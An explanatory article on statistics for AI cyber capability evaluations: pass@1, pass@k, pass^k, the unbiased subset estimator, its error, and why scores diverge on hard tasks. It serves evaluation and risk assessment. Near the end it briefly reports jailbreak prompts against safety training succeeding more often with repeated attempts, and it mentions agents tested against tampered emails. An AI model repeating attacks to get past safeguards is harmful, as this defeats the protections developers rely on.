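# Best-of-N sampling and pass@k in cyber capability evaluation: measuring rare successes

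## What a cyber evaluation measures, and why runs are repeated

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can carry out hacking tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking into a company network. Evaluators connect the model to a computer, give it a goal they can check, and record whether the model achieves it. AI developers test their own models, and outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular test them too.

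A model that fails a task may solve it on another attempt with nothing changed. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and must choose how to report the results. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. The two scores are close on easy tasks, but on hard tasks pass@k can be high enough to make a model look dangerous even when pass@1 makes it look harmless.

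### One task from start to finish

Many of the tasks come from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which teams race to solve security puzzles. Each puzzle hides a secret string, the flag, behind a vulnerability. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that evaluators like these tasks because grading them only requires a string match.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) turned 40 of these puzzles into Cybench, a public benchmark for AI agents. They took 17 tasks from the competition HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from Glacier and 2 from HKCert, all at professional level. The competitions provide a human measure of difficulty, the time the first team needed to solve each puzzle, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Every task also comes with a working solution script, so a broken puzzle can't explain an agent's failure.

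MOTP, an HKCert task, shows how an attempt works. The agent receives short instructions to capture the flag on a given web server, along with a list of the site's source files. It works inside a container (a sealed-off software environment) running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The live site runs in a separate container, which the agent can reach only over the network. The agent's copy of the source files has a dummy flag in place of the real one, but it does include a username and password. The login page also has a bug that lets a visitor bypass the one-time code. An agent that notices the credentials and the bug can log in to the live site and read the real flag.

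A language model only produces text, so it needs software around it, called a scaffold, to act. In Cybench, the scaffold sends the model the task description and its last three exchanges with the machine. The model replies with some reflection, a plan and one command, and the scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the record. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches the round limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at 15 when the agent worked without hints. The score is 1 if the correct flag appears in the answer or in the output of a command, and 0 otherwise. A run is one such attempt, from a fresh start to a score.

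An agent can make a good deal of progress on a task and still score 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore also split the tasks into questions that lead up to the flag, such as which file contains the credentials. In one run on MOTP, GPT-4o got four of the five right. Partial credit helps to find out where an agent gets stuck, but pass@1 and pass@k use only the 1 or 0.

The result belongs to the model together with its scaffold. Zhang and colleagues tried several scaffolds on their two strongest models, counting the best of three attempts. When they gave the agents a fuller terminal to work in, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% of tasks to 20%, while GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%. (With 40 tasks, one task is worth 2.5 points, so these are movements of one task and three.)

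Evaluators also limit how much text a model can process in a run, usually with a token budget, a token being a word or a piece of one. Cybench capped each round at 6,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, or at most 120,000 tokens over 15 rounds. AISI now allows up to 50 million tokens per run on its harder CTF tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A failure on a small budget is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would do on a large one.

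### From puzzles to networks

CTF tasks are limited stand-ins for real attacks. Ghanem noted that most run only on Linux, on a handful of containers that can all reach one another, with few false trails and nobody watching for intruders. A cyber range aims to be more realistic by simulating a network with separate segments and often several operating systems. The agent must move from machine to machine and apply what it learned in one place to another.

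AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as getting sensitive data out of a protected internal database. Evaluators can score the whole chain as a success or a failure, or count the steps completed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports both measures. Anthropic's model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

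Ranges take far longer to run than puzzles. The hardest one AISI has reported, Zero Energy, simulates a better-defended network in which AISI planted no route for the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Evaluators who use ranges therefore tend to have very few tasks and perhaps a dozen runs on each.

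### Why the same model succeeds and then fails

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so in theory every run should come out the same.

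An agent's score can change between runs even when the settings stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of problems solved. The differences persisted at temperature 0, because small rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

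In one pair of their runs, the model Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to add a method to a component of the web framework Django. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a remark about searching for the component, and the other with a remark about checking the source code. The first remark led to a search inside a single file and a patch in the wrong place, and the run failed. The second led to a search of the whole directory, a closer look at the code and a correct fix. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so an early difference in wording can lead to a different command, then different output to reason about, and eventually a different plan. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

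These were coding tasks, and most were much shorter than an attack on a range. But the mechanism does not depend on the subject, and Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to diverge more, though they did not test this. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), the one direct report from ranges, tested frontier systems on a set of open ranges and also found high variance from run to run. Some of the variation comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, timeouts, retry rules and slow or rate-limited services among the causes.

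It is therefore more useful to measure how often a model solves a task than whether it can. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat each task as having a fixed but unknown success rate, p. Each run is like a toss of a biased coin, in that the outcome can vary but p stays the same. This rate applies to a particular agent, environment and grading method, and may change if any of them changes. In Zero Energy, for example, a faulty router setting gave the agents direct access to internal services, which AISI had not intended, so the measured rates apply to that easier starting position.

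An agent's average success rate can also differ from its rate on every individual task. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, so its average is 35%.

### What the scores mean

N is the number of runs that the evaluators made on a task, and k is the number of attempts the model is allowed in scoring. Pass@1 is the probability that one run succeeds, averaged over the tasks, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged in the same way. The stricter pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. On one set of problems, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding agent DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

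The 1 in pass@1 is the number of attempts the score credits. It is sometimes confused with the number of runs used to estimate the score, which can be larger. Evaluators can estimate pass@1 from one run per task, as many papers do, or from ten, which gives a steadier estimate of the same quantity. They can also estimate pass@5 from ten runs.

Best-of-N sampling is a procedure, while pass@k is a score. In best-of-N sampling, an evaluator makes N runs and keeps the one that a check, called the verifier, selects as best. In a CTF task, the verifier is the flag match, which is practically error-free. With a perfect verifier, best-of-N succeeds exactly when at least one of the N runs succeeds, and pass@N measures how often that happens. A fallible verifier may select a failed run over a successful one, which makes the success rate of best-of-N lower than pass@N.

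Reports often mix up the number of tasks in the suite, the number of runs on each task, and the number of attempts allowed per task in the score. The results so far differ in all three.

| Result | Tasks | Runs per task | Attempts credited | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on Cybench, single attempt | 40 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o on Cybench, best of three | 40 | 3 | 3 | 17.5% |
| DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 10 | 5 | 52.9% |
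| Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 1 | 10 | 1 | 30% |

The two GPT-4o rows use the same model and scaffold, but the agent solved seven tasks instead of five when it got two more tries at each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score stayed at 17.5% under the same change, so readers can't correct for extra attempts by subtracting a fixed amount.

Both kinds of score can appear within a few lines of each other. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on one suite and, on another, that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. The first figure measures how often a single run succeeds, while the second counts a challenge as solved if any run succeeded. The second is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because solving a challenge once in two runs shows a very different level of ability from solving it once in two hundred.

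### What hangs on the figure

Developers compare results like these with danger thresholds they set in advance, and restrict models that cross them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. The version on general release reviews and patches code but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing demonstration exploits, and OpenAI at first reserved fuller access for a small group of testers (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Governments also act on such results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, 12 of 12 and 11 of 11 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

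An evaluation can mislead these readers by missing a rare ability, so that a developer treats a model as incapable of an attack that it would complete once in fifty tries. It can also overstate an ability, when one success in many attempts is taken to mean that the model succeeds reliably. More runs help with the first problem, and stating how many attempts the score allows helps with the second. AISI notes that a rise in success rate from 5% to 30% could take a model past a threshold that matters for risk, but that its own samples in that study were too small to establish the true rates.

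Evaluators commonly do ten runs per range, few enough for luck to affect the success count a lot. AISI's ten runs of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones gave three successes in April 2026. The results it published in May showed six successes in ten runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). We cannot tell from these counts alone whether the model or the set-up had improved, since two sets of ten runs with the same underlying success rate will quite often differ by that much.

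The rarer the success, the more likely a small number of runs is to miss it. Suppose a model's true success rate on some task is 2%. Each run fails with probability 0.98, so an evaluator who makes ten independent runs will see only failures about 82% of the time (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82).

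## Computing pass@k from a limited number of runs

The calculation behind that 82% also gives pass@k for a single task. At a success rate of p, k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used this score to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short Python problems. For three of the problems, the paper gives the chance that a single attempt passes as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula then gives a pass@12 of almost exactly 1 for the first problem, 0.89 for the second and 0.06 for the third.

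In practice, evaluators don't know p. They know only that c of their N runs succeeded, and they have to estimate pass@k from those two numbers. The older method was to make exactly k runs per task and check whether any succeeded, but Chen and colleagues pointed out that this can give very noisy results. They instead made 200 runs per problem, for values of k up to 100. They then needed a way to estimate the score for, say, ten attempts from all 200 runs.

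### Why the observed rate gives too low a score

The plug-in estimate of pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/N)^k, is too low on average. It substitutes the observed success rate, c/N, for the true rate p.

Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so its true pass@2 is 0.75. An evaluator runs it twice. A quarter of the time, both runs fail and the plug-in score is 0. Half the time, one run succeeds and the score is 0.75. In the remaining quarter, both succeed and the score is 1. The plug-in score therefore averages 0.625, below the true value of 0.75.

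The observed rate is right on average, so the error comes from the shape of the formula. As p increases, pass@k rises steeply at first and then levels off. Underestimating p therefore lowers the score by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. In the example, one success too few lowers the score by 0.75, while one too many raises it by only 0.25.

Chen and colleagues described the same fault in terms of sampling. The plug-in formula gives the chance of getting at least one success in k draws, with replacement, from the N recorded runs. The same failed run can therefore be drawn several times, whereas k fresh attempts would be k different runs.

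The error shrinks slowly as the number of runs grows, and Chen and colleagues found that some remained even when N was more than five times k. For a task with a 5% success rate, the true pass@12 is 0.46, but the plug-in score averages about 0.36 with 16 runs and about 0.43 with 60. Two laboratories testing the same model would therefore tend to report different scores just because one made more runs.

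### Counting subsets

Chen and colleagues removed this error by sampling without replacement. Their estimate of pass@k is the share of all k-run subsets of the N recorded runs that contain at least one success.

Nobody has to list the subsets to find this share. Write C(N, k) for the number of ways to pick k things out of N. A subset contains no success only if all its members come from the N − c failed runs, and there are C(N − c, k) subsets like that. So the estimate is

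1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

With four runs, one success and k = 2, there are six possible pairs of runs. Three of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 0.5. If fewer than k runs failed, every subset of k runs contains a success and the estimate is 1.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole evaluation equals the true pass@k. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) gave a short proof in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. Any subset chosen before looking at the results consists of k independent runs, so the probability that it contains a success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimate is an average over all such subsets, so its expected value is also 1 − (1 − p)^k. The subsets overlap heavily, but this does not affect the argument, because expected values add up whether or not the quantities are independent.

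Chen and colleagues proved by algebra that the expected share of all-failure subsets is (1 − p)^k. The chance of exactly i successes in N runs is C(N, i) p^i (1 − p)^(N−i). Multiplying this by the share of all-failure subsets, C(N − i, k) / C(N, k), and cancelling factorials gives C(N − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(N−i). This equals (1 − p)^k times the chance of i successes in N − k runs. Those chances sum to 1 over all possible i, so the total is (1 − p)^k.

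The method needs at least k runs, because it counts subsets of size k. Walder and Karkhanis showed that no unbiased method can avoid this limit. Any estimate based on N runs assigns a score to each possible number of successes, so its expected value is a polynomial in p of degree at most N, while the true pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. With a single run, the expected value is a straight line in p and pass@2 is a curve, so no choice of scores can make the two agree for every p. Reporting pass@k for k above N therefore relies on a further assumption about the model's success rates.

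Calculating the estimate directly can cause trouble, because the numbers of subsets are enormous: C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues avoided this by simplifying the ratio and multiplying it out one term at a time. Milletarì and Kundu gave a product with k factors, each of the form (N − c − j) / (N − j), with j running from 0 to k − 1. An equivalent version has one factor per success, which is convenient when successes are rare:

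C(N − c, k) / C(N, k) = (1 − k/N) × (1 − k/(N−1)) × … × (1 − k/(N−c+1))

Every factor lies between 0 and 1 as long as at least k runs failed, so no large number ever appears.

One batch of N runs gives an estimate of pass@k for every k from 1 to N, and at k = 1 the formula reduces to c/N. These estimates describe the model at the settings the evaluators used, which may suit one k better than another. For a mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, so a large set of them is more likely to include a correct one.

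### Sixteen runs, twelve attempts

OpenAI used N = 16 and k = 12 when it tested GPT-5.2 on CTF tasks. With one success, the subset formula always gives a score of k/N, the chance that the successful run is among the k picked. Here that is 12/16 = 0.75. With two successes, the chance of picking neither is (1 − 12/16) × (1 − 12/15) = 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the score is 0.95.

| Successes in 16 runs | Observed rate | Plug-in pass@12 | Subset pass@12 | Best 12 of the 16 |
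|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.54 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.97 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 5 | 31% | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

A single successful run therefore raises a task's score from 0 to 0.75. Suppose the true success rate is 1%, which makes the true pass@12 0.11. About 15% of 16-run evaluations will include at least one success and score the task at 0.75 or more. The other 85% will score it at 0. These scores average to the true value, but no single evaluation can produce a score close to it. At the other end of the table, a model that succeeds in three of 16 runs gets almost the same score as one that succeeds in all of them.

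The last column of the table is there because OpenAI's description is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 16 runs at every CTF task and gives pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (runs). If OpenAI averaged over all subsets of 12, as Chen and colleagues did, a task with one success scores 0.75. If "best set" means the most favourable 12 of the 16 runs, the same task scores 1, because the evaluator can always choose a set that includes the success, and the reported score is really pass@16. Or OpenAI may have made several batches of 16, perhaps with different prompts or scaffolds, and reported the best one, which would favour the luckiest batch.

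The readings agree on tasks the model never solved and, if there was only one batch, on tasks it solved five or more times. For tasks solved once, the first two readings differ by 25 percentage points. OpenAI compared this score with the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.2 did not reach the High level. To check how close the model came, a reader would need the number of successes on each task.

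### How far off the estimate can be

The usual measure of this kind of noise is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value if someone repeated the whole evaluation many times. It is the square root of the variance, and the variance follows from the definition. Write h(c) for the score that the subset formula gives to c successes, and P(c) for the probability of getting c successes in N runs. Then

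variance = Σ h(c)² P(c) − (true pass@k)²

where the sum runs over c from 0 to N. Milletarì and Kundu derived this result, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced a benchmark for agents doing office work, contains the same formula and traces it to statistical theory from the 1940s. The following values are for k = 12 and a true success rate of 5%, where the correct score is 0.46.

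| Runs made (N) | Standard error of the pass@12 estimate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.41 |
| 24 | 0.33 |
| 48 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.11 |

With 16 runs, the typical error is nearly as large as the quantity being estimated. Averaging over all 1,820 subsets of 12 runs helps little because any two subsets share at least eight runs, and nine on average, so they are largely the same. Averaging only starts to help much when N is several times k.

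For large N, Walder and Karkhanis showed that the variance is approximately k² p (1 − p)^(2k−1) / N, so quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the standard error. The approximation is too low for small samples. At N = 16, it gives a standard error of 0.37 in this example, while the exact value is 0.41.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on another type of language model, recommends making two to four times as many runs as k, which would be 24 to 48 runs here. The recommendation is based on margins of error for whole benchmarks, such as a worst case of about two percentage points over 974 programming problems, where the errors on individual tasks largely cancel out. They can't cancel out for an evaluator measuring a single task, who would still have a standard error of 0.33 with 24 runs or 0.22 with 48.

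When k equals N, there is only one subset of size k, the full set of runs. The estimate is 1 if any run succeeded and 0 if every run failed, so one success in 16 runs gives the same score as 16 successes. The estimate is a single yes-or-no observation regardless of N, and its variance is q(1 − q), where q is the true pass@N.

In the GPT-5.2 tests, OpenAI counted a cyber range scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier model, passed seven of the nine scenarios and GPT-5.2 passed six, with the difference due entirely to the Financial Capital scenario. If both models had a 4% success rate per trial on that scenario, each would pass with probability 0.48, and they would get different results about half the time. The published result is therefore quite compatible with no difference between the models on that scenario. The number of successes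 in each set of 16 trials would be much more informative.

Estimating the error from the runs themselves is also a problem, because the variance formula contains p and evaluators usually substitute the observed rate. As Milletarì and Kundu noted, the estimated standard error is then zero whenever all runs fail or all succeed, although neither outcome proves that p is 0 or 1. OpenAI computed its confidence intervals for pass@1 with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the recorded attempts. It cautioned that these intervals can be too narrow when a task's success rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. If all the recorded attempts failed, every new sample also consists only of failures.

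### The same count for consistent success

Pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, equals p^k for a single task. Its estimator comes from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools while dealing with a user, and works by the same counting. Out of all subsets of k runs, take the share in which every run succeeded:

C(c, k) / C(N, k)

This estimate is unbiased by the same argument, since each subset of k runs consists entirely of successes with probability p^k. It is 0 whenever there are fewer than k successes. The plug-in version, (c/N)^k, is too high on average here, rather than too low, because p^k gets steeper as p increases.

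Consider a task that a model solved in eight of 16 runs.

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 |

At k = 1 the two measures are identical. By k = 4, the same eight successes support a score of 0.96 or of 0.04, depending on whether the model needs to succeed once or every time. (The plug-in version of pass^4 would be 0.06.)

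For a defender, the stricter measure, pass^k, is often the natural one. In *DUMA-Bench*, Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents stay secure while handling emails, customer records and similar material that an attacker may have tampered with. A run counted as a success if the agent broke none of the task's security rules, such as a ban on refunds to unverified customers. They ran each task five times and reported pass^k for every k up to 5. An agent that succeeds in four of the five runs has a pass^1 of 0.8, a pass^2 of 0.6 and a pass^5 of 0. The attacker succeeds in the remaining run, so the attacker's pass@k is k/5, which equals 1 minus the agent's pass^k.

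These formulas apply to one task at a time, and the results are then averaged over tasks. Putting a benchmark's overall success rate into a formula instead generally gives a different number for any k above 1, because tasks differ in difficulty.

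## Why pass@1 and pass@k can tell different stories on hard tasks

A suite's pass@k is the average of its tasks' own scores:

suite pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model can have the same pass@1 on two suites but very different scores at higher k. Suppose it has a 10% success rate on every task in one suite. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. In another suite, the same model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 10%, because extra attempts don't solve any new tasks.

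| Success rates in the suite | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 65% | 99.997% |
| 20% on half the tasks, 0% on the other half | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 100% on a tenth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The top and bottom rows show the limits: a suite with a pass@1 of 10% must have a pass@10 between 10% and 65%. The upper limit exists because pass@k levels off as a task's success rate rises, which is also why the plug-in estimate was too low. Raising one task's rate from 10% to 20% adds 24 points to its pass@10, while lowering another's from 10% to 0% takes away 65. Spreading the rates out while keeping the same average therefore always lowers the suite's pass@k, which is highest when all the rates are equal.

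Pass@k on real suites can fall far below that upper limit. If DeepSWE-preview had solved every problem at the same rate, its pass@1 of 34.4% would have meant a pass@5 of 88%, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9%. The agent solved some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever, and extra attempts added little to either.

### How two models swap places

On a single task, the model with the higher success rate has the higher pass@k for every k. Across several tasks, which model has the higher average pass@k can change as k grows. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in its appendix that also works for three CTF tasks. Model A solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and Model B with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25.

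| k | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.4% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 66.8% | 46.6% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 11 | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| 20 | 67.3% | 83.9% |
| 100 | 69.8% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 87.7% | 100% |

Model A scores four times as high as Model B on a single attempt, but Model B leads from k = 11 onwards. Wang and colleagues put the crossing at roughly k = 20, but Model B is 17 points ahead by then. Model A almost always solves its two easy tasks within five attempts. After that, it can improve only on the remaining task, where it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Model B is mediocre on every task but can solve each of them given a few dozen attempts.

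The same kind of reversal occurs in practice on coding benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested four models on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. At pass@1 the models were almost level, with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 at 41.4%, GPT-4o at 41.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 40.3% and GPT-4o-mini at 39.0%. At pass@200, GPT-4o reached 60.6%, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 reached only 53.2%, narrowly the lowest of the four.

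The reversals were clearer between base models and instruct models. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruct model has been trained further to give one good answer to a request. The instruct version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had a much higher pass@1 than the base version, but the base version overtook it at large k. Wang and colleagues found that on two sets of fairly easy Python problems, every base model they compared caught up with or overtook its instruct version. On the harder LiveCodeBench, only those in the DeepSeek family did. Reversals are therefore common but not guaranteed, particularly on hard tasks.

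Wang and colleagues attributed this to a lack of variety in the instruct models' answers. One of their experiments shows why variety matters. They had GPT-4o-mini write five plans for each of 75 problems, then write 25 programs from each plan. They left out problems that the model always or never solved. Once the plan was fixed, the success rates moved towards 0% or 100%, so whether an attempt succeeded depended mostly on the plan.

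The model's success rate on a task is then roughly the chance that it picks a workable plan. If training makes the model favour one plan per task, its success rate rises on tasks where that plan works and falls towards zero on the rest. As a result, pass@1 can rise while pass@k at large k falls.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this on CTF tasks too. The researchers studied how an attacker with little computing power might improve an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct. They used InterCode CTF, a collection of puzzles from a competition for high school students, with 54 tasks in a development set and 36 in a test set. They ran the agent on the development set and trained the model on the 33 runs that captured a flag. After five epochs, the model beat the original on the test set across the values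 of k they tried. After ten epochs, it had a higher pass@1 on the development set, but its pass@k at larger k was lower on both sets.

Part of the pass@1 gain may come from memorization, since the training runs came from the same 54 puzzles. Memorization would not explain the drop at larger k, which Wei and colleagues attribute to less varied attempts. An evaluator who saw only the pass@1 results would have concluded that the extra training made the model more capable, while one who saw only the pass@10 results could have concluded the opposite.

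### Why large k depends on the hardest tasks

As k grows, gains in pass@k come increasingly from tasks the model rarely solves. After 100 attempts, a task with a 5% success rate has a 0.6% chance of still being unsolved, compared with 90% for a task with a 0.1% rate. As a rule of thumb, k attempts are enough to solve tasks with success rates well above 1/k but not those with rates well below it. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 therefore mainly adds tasks with rates between about 0.1% and 1%, and how much the score rises depends on how many of those the suite contains.

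In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled answers repeatedly on several kinds of task and found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time reached 43%. These models are now old, but people who talk about scaling up repeated attempts usually still have this pattern of growth in mind.

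Brown and colleagues found that they could often describe the growth with a formula of this form, where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the benchmark:

pass@k ≈ exp(−a k^(−b))

Taking logarithms gives −ln(pass@k) ≈ a k^(−b), which is a power law, so every tenfold increase in k multiplies −ln(pass@k) by the same factor. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a of about 1.84 and b of about 0.21. It would give a pass@10 of 32% and a pass@100 of 50%, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 16 to 17 points in this range.

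This seems odd at first, because a single task's chance of remaining unsolved after k attempts, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. If every SWE-bench Lite issue had a 15.9% success rate per attempt, 14 samples would solve 91% of them and 250 would solve practically all.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) resolved the puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* A simple case shows how the argument works. Suppose that the success rates in a large suite are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over all those rates:

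∫ (1 − p)^k dp from 0 to 1 = 1/(k + 1)

If the per-attempt success rates in a suite are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, pass@1 is 50%, and about 9% of the tasks are unsolved after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. If every task had a 50% success rate instead, pass@1 would be the same, but only 0.1% would be unsolved after 10 attempts. In the evenly spread suite, each task's chance of remaining unsolved still falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But the easy tasks are solved early, so those left after k attempts are mostly tasks with success rates below about 1/k. Such tasks make up about 1/k of the suite, so the unsolved share of the whole suite follows a power law.

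Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. If the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like C p^(b−1), for some constants C and b, then at large k

−ln(pass@k) ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which is just a fixed number once b is known. The even spread is the case b = 1. When b is below 1, tasks pile up near zero and the growth is slower. At b = 0.2, for example, ten times as many attempts reduce the left-hand side by only 37%. They also proved the converse, under mild conditions: a suite that follows a power law at large k must have success rates distributed this way near zero.

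To check this, they used existing data from the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and from several leading models on 159 prompts designed to get around their safety training. The curve for each problem or prompt was exponential, as expected. The averages followed power laws, except on Llama 3 8B, where the attacks on safety training succeeded faster than any power law. Every prompt worked within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very hard cases to slow the average.

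None of those data came from CTF tasks. A security suite may also contain tasks the model can't solve at all, because it lacks some knowledge or a tool, in which case the power law can't hold as k keeps growing. If p is 0 on a fifth of the tasks, pass@k levels off at 80%, whereas the power law approaches 100%. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) cautioned in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that some datasets may not follow a power law, and that those that do usually follow it only at large k. Even without a power law, the score on any suite at large k depends on the tasks with very low success rates, and whether another task's success rate is 25% or 75% hardly matters.

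### Gaps measured on security tasks

Few publications report scores at several values of k for the same model on the same security tasks. The following table compares three such results with the score expected if the model had the same success rate on every task. The two Cybench results use the single-attempt and best-of-three scores reported by Zhang and colleagues. The last row comes from *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security tasks, on which eleven models each made four attempts per task.

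| Model and suite | pass@1 | k | pass@k | pass@k with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Cybench | 12.5% | 3 | 17.5% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Cybench | 17.5% | 3 | 17.5% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, *CWE-bench* | 67.1% | 4 | 79.2% | 99% |

In all three cases, the extra attempts gained much less than they would have if all the tasks were equally difficult. The Cybench figures are rough, since the pass@1 scores come from one run on each of only 40 tasks. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 are firmer. It solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts and succeeded in 67.1% of all attempts. Its average success rate on the tasks it solved at least once was therefore 67.1/79.2, or about 85%. Most of its failures came from the 20.8% of tasks that it never solved.

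Wei and colleagues computed pass@k for k from 1 to 10, using 12 runs of their Qwen agent on each task in three suites: the 36 InterCode test puzzles, 200 puzzles from New York University's annual competition, and the 40 Cybench tasks. The score rose significantly with k, though the gains shrank at higher k. They published the curves only as a plot, apart from a pass@1 of 58% on the InterCode test set.

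OpenAI ran a similar test before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took on the role of a well-funded attacker and trained the model further on 264 CTF challenges. They also wanted to know whether repeated attempts alone could make up for the model's weaknesses, so they plotted pass@k on CTF tasks. From a curve fitted to the measured scores, they estimated that it would take 367 attempts per task to reach 75% on challenges at professional level. (The caption to the plot speaks of hundreds of attempts to reach 50%, so the target is a little unclear.)

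Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve that replaces the exponent k in the single-task formula with k^α, so later attempts count for less when α is below 1. They explained α as measuring correlation between attempts, meaning that a model that has failed once tends to fail again in the same way. But differences in difficulty between tasks would alone bend the curve in the same direction, even if every run were independent. The average over a suite can't separate the two explanations.

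Published CTF scores are hard to compare because they use different values of k. Wei and colleagues listed how many attempts earlier evaluations allowed: three for Cybench, five for the New York University suite, ten in the UK and US institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's o3 and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Readers can't convert a pass@30 score into a pass@3 score without the success rates of the individual tasks. They also can't be sure which model would score higher at the same k, because pass@k curves can cross.

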